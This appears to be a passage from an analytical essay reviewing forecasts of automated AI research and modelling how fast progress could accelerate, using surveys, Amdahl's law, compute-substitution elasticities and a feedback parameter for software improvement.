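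Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define it roughly as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers, even the best in the world, than do without AI. Kokotajlo had been the most bullish of them in August, giving even odds that such an AI would arrive before 2029. The group now also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

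They used several methods:

| What they extrapolated | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Research taste, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift in software research per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
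| Staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

These dates are less independent than they appear, because most of the methods rely on METR's report or on data from Anthropic. The earliest date is the least trustworthy. In August, the most aggressive version of the full model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. When something that unlikely happens, the model is probably wrong somewhere, and selecting the few runs that matched doesn't correct the error. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion.

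The update also closes most of the gap between coding and research by assuming that research taste will keep improving linearly. At that rate, taste would stop being an obstacle in 2027. The assumption may be right for the quick decisions that fill a researcher's day, but there is much less evidence about choices whose results take years to appear.

### Doubts about 2027

Some people who take the acceleration seriously still find these dates too early. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz thought the shift toward earlier dates was right, and that many people should have made it months before, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace. But Mowshowitz worried that some people now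 treated superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to doubt that AI was the main cause of the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. If Anthropic had twice as much computing power for experiments as its usual trend would suggest, that alone could make progress 1.24 times as fast, and AI would then account for less of the acceleration.

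Tadepalli also considers the necessary speed-up implausible. Researchers' labor is only one input to progress, so AI has to speed it up by much more than a factor of two to double the overall pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated that doubling the pace would require a factor of about ten, close to the factor of 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. Tadepalli calculated that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI gave its own researchers a similar choice, the median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to have the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculated that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

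This is a good objection to the polls, but 1.3 is too low an estimate of AI's total effect because OpenAI's question compared the latest AI with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, rather than with no AI. The two companies may also differ.

Tadepalli also argues that Google DeepMind caught up with its Gemini 4 models, which would be odd if better internal AI had given its rivals a decisive lead. Tadepalli's last argument is that AI that excels at AI research may still need data from other fields before it can do everyone else's work. This bears more on superintelligence than on when AI research will be automated, since someone could accept it and still expect AI research to run without people in 2027.

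### Company targets and Jack Clark's forecast

Companies' target dates are harder to interpret than forecasts. In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). OpenAI set this target and will also decide what counts as meeting it. It met its earlier goal of a research intern on time, but under a definition that included human direction. A "legitimate AI researcher" could likewise run projects well while people still choose them, so OpenAI could meet its 2028 target without fully automating its research.

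Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make this prediction checkable and rated it about 6 percent likely, while giving Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all. With the deadline months away, the best public models still fall short of Epoch's standard for employees, though Anthropic has stronger unreleased models.

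In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a more than 60 percent chance that AI research would be done with no human involvement by the end of 2028. By this he meant that an AI could plausibly build its own successor. He expected a demonstration with a smaller model first, since the largest models are expensive and take many people to build.

Clark relied on many benchmarks that had all moved in the same direction. On one, agents try to reproduce the results of published papers from their code, and the best score rose from about 21.5 percent in September 2024 to 95.5 percent in December 2025. On another, agents post-train small models to do better on standard tests. The best agents scored 25 to 28 percent in spring 2026, compared with 51 percent for versions that companies' own researchers had trained.

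Clark concluded that AI could automate much or perhaps all of AI engineering, but that it was unclear how much of the research it could do. He thinks this may not matter much because, as Anthropic also argues, most progress doesn't take radical ideas. AI that can't produce them could still improve itself, but more slowly. The weak point in his forecast is that nearly all of these benchmarks have a fixed score. The forecast also depends on agents getting much better at research without a fixed score, unless such research is rarely necessary.

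### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

The largest gap between tasks and occupations in any well-known forecast comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Grace and colleagues asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others the same question about every occupation, and the median forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

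If the 69-year gap reflects what researchers believe, they expect jobs to contain a great deal that no list of tasks captures, such as unwritten knowledge and coordination with other people. Slow adoption can't explain the gap if respondents followed the instructions, which were to consider what was feasible rather than what firms would use.

The other explanation is the wording of the questions. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile the answers. Those asked about occupations had first considered several specific jobs and then one likely to be among the last automated. That invites people to think of the hardest case, whereas "every task" may bring to mind a typical one.

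Wording probably accounts for most of the 69-year gap, because the definitions are so similar that a real difference that large is hard to believe. Some of the gap could still be real, since people who picture a whole job may remember obstacles that they overlook when they think about tasks. Either way, 2116 is a poor forecast for AI research because it covers every job, including physical ones, and the researchers answered in 2023, before AI agents could do much.

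### A panel that asked about tasks and occupations together

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe a wording problem in an early question, which asked panelists to predict what the panel would later conclude. They also explain that the first report misdescribed the answers. The institute corrected the report.

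The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and the year they expected this if it happened. The definition requires a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

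- It can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AI research will be fully automated before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, and their median year was 2047. Because the median years assume that full automation happens, the experts' figures imply only about a 40 percent chance of it by 2050, which is half of 80 percent.

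This forecast covers many occupations. AI research is only one of them, so it could be automated much earlier. It could also be automated later, because the definition lets AI fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, and in AI research those tasks might include choosing which questions to study.

The same panel expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by 2030, or by 2028 according to the superforecasters. The experts therefore expected about twenty years to pass between AI doing a full day's programming and AI doing nearly all professional work on a computer. Lifland and colleagues expect most of that progress to happen quickly once AI does its own research. Their forecast of 35 to 65 percent for all white-collar work before 2028 is far above the experts' roughly 20 percent by 2039. Different definitions can't explain such a large disagreement,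 although the panel answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

AI has often completed difficult tasks sooner than forecasters expected. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that in 2025 the median expert on the same panel gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November 2026. Spread evenly over the period, that 60 percent would be about a 4 percent chance for each year.

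Software agents also improved faster than expected. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best model's 50 percent time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too conservative, and by November the horizon was about a work week on METR's newer, longer tasks. The panel's experts expected an 80 percent horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

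Progress has also fallen short of some expectations. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was little more than two. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65 percent of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, which they later revised to 75 percent. The scenario predicted that the best score on a standard coding benchmark would reach 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue slightly beat the prediction. AI's contribution to research fell short, mainly because the forecasters had overestimated how much AI was helping at the start.

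One-year forecasts have been more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for a set of extremely hard math problems was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent. The main miss was a cybersecurity benchmark, on which AI beat the forecast by 20 points.

An earlier analysis from Open Philanthropy comes closest to measuring this gap. In a forecasting tournament with prize money, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated other indicators, including, to a lesser extent, economic ones. This would be expected if AI learns tasks faster than people expect but changes the economy more slowly than they expect. The analysis was preliminary and covers a period before today's agents.

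Forecasters also tend to shift their dates in the same direction at around the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that nearly everyone it tracked moved their dates later or left them unchanged during 2025, and that everyone who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. When forecasters all respond to the same few results, their agreement in November is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters.

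Forecasters' accuracy on average may not help much in predicting the date of full automation. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed an older survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted 32 milestones, and judged their predictions "just right" overall. But full automation requires AI to meet every requirement, so meeting some early doesn't make up for meeting others late. If AI meets two of the five requirements three years earlier than predicted, one on time and two three years late, the average error is zero, but full automation is still three years late.

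## How fast would AI progress be with most, and then all, of the research automated?

If AI meets most of the requirements for full automation years before it meets the last one, research at AI companies will be mostly automated during those years. The work that people still do will limit how much faster the research can go. The table uses Amdahl's law to calculate the speedup relative to a research program in which people do everything.

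| Share automated | AI 10 times as fast as people | AI 100 times as fast | AI infinitely fast | AI 100 times as fast, half the remaining human work dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 | 9.3 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 | 29 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 | 67 |

When AI does 80 percent of the work, making the AI faster hardly speeds up research, but cutting the remaining human work in half nearly doubles the speed. A company could do this by no longer having people approve every experiment, though uncaught mistakes might cause problems later. When AI does 99 percent of the work, its speed matters much more.

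These figures assume that researchers move to the tasks AI can't do. That may be optimistic, since an engineer who has written code for ten years won't necessarily be good at choosing research questions. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives the most that research effort could grow if everyone did move and AI labor were unlimited:

(1/(1 − α))^(1/(1 − σ))

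Here α is the automated share and σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. If σ is 0, the formula gives the same speedups of 5, 20 and 100 as Amdahl's law. If σ is higher, a company can partly make up for scarce human work, for example by running hundreds of experiments when researchers don't have time to pick the ten worth running. If the replaced researchers stay idle, the exponent drops to σ/(1 − σ), as in Jones and Tonetti's calculations for the whole economy.

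| Share automated | Replaced researchers idle, σ = 0.3 | Everyone moves, σ = 0.3 | Everyone moves, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0 | 10 | 62 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 72 | 2,200 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 720 | 134,000 |

The last column is not a forecast. Tadepalli took 0.61 from a model of automation across the economy, and considers anything from 0 to 0.83 possible. The formula also assumes unlimited AI labor. In the same model, research effort can't exceed the combined labor of people and AI, so a company whose AI supplies 20 times as much labor as its staff can raise its research effort at most 21-fold. A large increase therefore requires AI that is cheap to run as well as able to do most of the tasks. Even then, progress may not speed up as much as research effort does, because researchers also need chips for their experiments.

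### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

Automated researchers could write a thousand training scripts in an afternoon and then wait weeks for the chips to run them. Experiments already take up most of the computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into final training runs.

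Researchers can save computing power by designing better experiments, testing ideas on small models and stopping bad runs early. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labor can replace computing power. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek reacted between 2014 and 2024 as computing got cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a 1 percent fall in that relative price leads companies to use 2 percent more computing per employee, the elasticity of substitution is 2.

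Whitfill and Wu first estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would make labor a good substitute for computing power. But the largest models had also grown much larger, and a realistic test of a new idea may have to grow with them. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted how many experiments scaled to those models a company could run, the estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers don't help without extra experiments.

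The two results have opposite implications for AI that improves itself on a fixed stock of chips. With an elasticity above 1, progress could keep accelerating. With an elasticity below 1, that could happen only if ideas became so much easier to find that a fixed human staff would also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data don't show which of these possibilities is right. They include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that computing for research was always a third of computing for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The 10 percent estimate suggests a very different ratio. A wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true one had stayed constant, but if it changed much over the decade, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

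### Forethought and Epoch AI on the limits of computing power

Epoch AI has argued that computing power would stop a software-driven acceleration early. It pointed to US manufacturing, where the elasticity between labor and capital is about 0.7, and said that an elasticity this low would end the acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) translates such figures into a maximum speed. If labor and computing power have equal weight and the computing power stays fixed, even unlimited labor can't make progress faster than this:

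| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum pace of progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | no maximum |

The manufacturing figure implies a maximum of about six times today's pace. Forethought finds that implausibly low for an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers, who could optimize every piece of code and get far more out of each experiment. A washing machine factory has no comparable room for improvement. Economists have also usually estimated these elasticities from cases where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automation could multiply research labor by thousands. Forethought therefore thinks the elasticity in AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

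Even a value of 0.83 would slow progress considerably, long before it neared the maximum of 32. By the same formula, ten times as much labor would make progress only 2.8 times as fast, and a thousand times as much would make it about 10 times as fast.

Forethought argues that better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If training a model of a given ability takes half as much computing, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Skeptics reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and those models keep growing. But over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments fell. If they were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought sees no sign that it did.

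This is good evidence against the strictest version of the objection, but weaker evidence against the view that improvements need scale to be useful. Tadepalli describes a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older model designs with and without individual innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefits depend on scale, so most of the gain would not have appeared without bigger training runs. However, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found improvements that suit large models because they expected to train large models, and that they might have looked for others if the supply of chips had been fixed.

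Newer work hasn't settled the question. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence on computing power mixed. Forethought put the chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement within a year, without more hardware, at 10 to 40 percent.

All of this assumes a fixed stock of chips, but global AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. So if labor can't replace experiments at all, progress will still continue, but how fast companies can buy chips will limit its pace, however much labor is automated.

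### The feedback condition

Once AI does all the research, a company that makes its models twice as efficient to run can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. The extra researchers then look for further improvements, but these are harder to find because the easy ones have already been made. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether the extra researchers outweigh the added difficulty.

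Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

rate of improvement = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is research effort. λ measures how much more effort speeds up progress at a given time, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better. If AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). It rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if

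r = λ/β > 1

The parameter r is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r is above 1, doubling the effort more than doubles software quality, and therefore the number of automated researchers, so the next doubling of quality comes sooner. If r is below 1, each doubling of quality takes longer than the last.

Researchers estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of software quality by that of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of AI models has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and staff at leading companies by a factor of about 2.4. Dividing the logarithm of the first factor by the logarithm of the second gives an r of 1.07.

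*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measured effort by the number of published papers. An earlier study by Erdil and colleagues looked at computer chess. The ranges are 90 or 95 percent intervals.

| Area | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Efficiency of AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
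| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1, but that estimate leaves out relevant research. Ho and Whitfill counted papers on language processing, but language models also rely on ideas from other fields. For example, the Transformer uses a type of connection inspired by work in computer vision. The omission could make the estimate of r too high or too low, depending on whether the missing research grew faster or slower than the research they counted.

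The estimates of r come from years in which companies were adding chips as well as researchers. Ho and Whitfill calculate that computing makes up about two-thirds of research spending. If computing power stays fixed while labor grows, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1, r must be divided by three. That lowers 1.89 to 0.63 and puts all of their estimates below the threshold. This is an important correction, and it makes estimates of r from past data a poor guide to what would happen with a fixed stock of chips.

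Other corrections would raise r. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. They also treat better AI as more researchers of the same quality, although a brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded that feedback could plausibly overcome diminishing returns. It's hard to be more definite with the present data.

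### Ten doublings

Small differences in r have large effects after a few doublings. Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's estimates to get an r of about 1.4, and assumed that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, roughly today's pace. The table compares this r with two lower values, with β set to 1 for simplicity.

| Doubling | r = 1.4 | r = 1 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
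| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 2nd | 3.4 months | 4.5 months | 5.9 months |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | 4.5 months | 7.8 months |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 14 months |
| 10th | 11 days | 4.5 months | 4.5 years |
| All ten | 17 months | 3.8 years | 18 years |

After ten doublings, software is about a thousand times as good in every column. With r at 1.4, this takes less than a year and a half, and by the end progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. With r at 0.6, it takes most of two decades, so people would have that long to adapt.

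The equation can't hold forever, because with r at 1.4 it predicts infinitely good software after about 19 months. r would have to fall well before then as software approached physical limits, but nobody knows how much software could improve first.

The table also starts from today's pace, although full automation could bring a sudden jump in research labor. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the work of between 2 million and 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than current models. But a company probably couldn't use that many at once. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. Adding more engineers wouldn't let them do it in ten minutes, because they have to try something, see what happens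 and try again. Leading AI companies' training runs can take three months or more, and researchers often need the results before they can plan the next one.

Trammell argues that the outcome depends on how fast the tools for dividing and coordinating research improve. If they keep up with the growing number of automated researchers, the usual condition on r still applies. If they lag somewhat, an explosion happens more slowly. If they lag further, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising. Nobody has measured how fast these tools improve. Copies of one AI model should be easy to coordinate, but they tend to share blind spots.

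### Why a late takeoff could be a steep one

Tasks that are hard to automate would delay a takeoff, but they could also make it more sudden. By Amdahl's law, if AI is 100 times as fast as people, automating the last 1% of the research only doubles its overall speed, from about 50 to 100 times the original. If AI is 1,000 times as fast, the same step raises the overall speed from about 91 to 1,000 times the original. The longer the last tasks take to automate, the faster AI becomes at the others in the meantime, and the bigger the final jump. Someone who thinks research taste will take a decade to automate therefore has reason to expect a later but more sudden takeoff.

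This argument assumes that the list of human tasks stays fixed, that AI does the last tasks as quickly as the others, and that nothing else holds research back. The third assumption is the most doubtful. With an elasticity of 0.83 between labor and computing power, raising research labor from 91 to 1,000 times its original level would speed up progress from about 6 to 10 times the original pace, which would still be a dramatic change but less than a doubling.

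### Why the gains could come gradually

Alternatively, AI may take over research gradually, with no decisive last task. Tadepalli estimates that each time AI's time horizon doubles, AI takes over about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. Starting from 20 percent, the human share would fall to 8 percent, then 3.2 percent, then 1.3 percent. The maximum speedup under Amdahl's law would rise from 5 times to 12.5, 31 and then 78 times. Progress could become very fast, but without a jump, because the human share never reaches zero. However, the estimate assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI, and task length doesn't reliably predict difficulty.

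In this model, acceleration can sustain itself before full automation if AI takes over tasks quickly enough and also gets cheaper to run quickly enough. Both conditions held in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. That figure isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the input ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and the model leaves out computing power for experiments. The more robust finding is that the cost of running AI is the likelier obstacle, since it was the tighter of the two constraints in 80 percent of the simulations.

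Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI companies are to this point. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index made research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made research four times as productive by the time of Opus 4.8. If AI made no difference at the time of 3.7 Sonnet, the gain was about 9 percent per point. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overrate how much AI helps them. But the 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and recent models probably add more per point than earlier ones did.

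A burst of progress can also run out. Suppose two processes each use half of a company's training budget, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training 1.8 times as efficient overall, and even making it infinitely efficient would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be most useful where it can easily check its own results, such as making models run faster. Some of those improvements are tightly limited. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, using the rest can at most double its speed.

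### What the evidence can distinguish

Participants in CSET's July 2025 workshop disagreed about which of these processes would dominate. CSET describes four possibilities:

- AI automates more and more of the research, and each improvement speeds up the next.
- AI automates more and more of the research, but the improvements become too small to sustain the acceleration.
- AI automates only some kinds of work, and the rest limits overall progress.
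- People keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do and that further progress requires.

In the last case, AI research could go very fast and still need people. This has already happened to some extent, for example, in code review at Anthropic.

CSET concluded that evidence gathered in advance might not settle the dispute, because each side can explain away results that seem to contradict its view. If AI struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress will see a basic limitation, while people who expect fast progress will blame poor software tools. If AI automates another set of tasks, people who expect slow progress can say that those tasks were the easy ones.

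Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures more recent than the workshop, in which the share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast in October also suggests that some of the speed-up comes well before full automation. This counts against the idea that almost nothing changes until the last task is automated. It is much weaker evidence against a later jump, since Amdahl's law also predicts a modest speed-up at first and a much larger one near the end.

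The acceleration therefore looks more likely to start gradually than suddenly, and it has arguably begun. How steep it becomes depends mainly on whether a fixed stock of chips can run enough experiments to keep automated researchers busy.

### From AI research to other jobs

Some of CSET's participants thought it was obvious that AI able to do all AI research would also be good at most other work. Others expected a delay between the two, because an AI company has unusually good data on its own work. It can record every experiment its researchers run, but it knows far less about how a wholesaler decides which customers get extra time to pay.

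AI research also provides quick feedback. An agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improved. Feedback is slower in many other fields. A biologist may have to wait weeks for cells to grow before planning the next experiment, and a thousand AI biologists would have to wait just as long. Good simulations or automated laboratories could shorten the wait in some fields, but it isn't clear which.

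Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones. AI could improve quickly at making training efficient, and at similar work such as mathematics and programming, but slowly at jobs where good data are scarce.

The delay could be short if automated researchers found a way for AI to learn a new job from a few examples, as people do. This is a plausible goal for automated research, but AI doesn't need that skill to speed up its own training, so AI companies might automate their research long before AI can learn this way.

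Before firms could use even a very capable agent, they would have to give it access to their records, reorganize the work around it and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. The agent would also need chips to run on, and an AI company may have little reason to rent them out for bookkeeping as long as it can gain more by using them to develop its next model.
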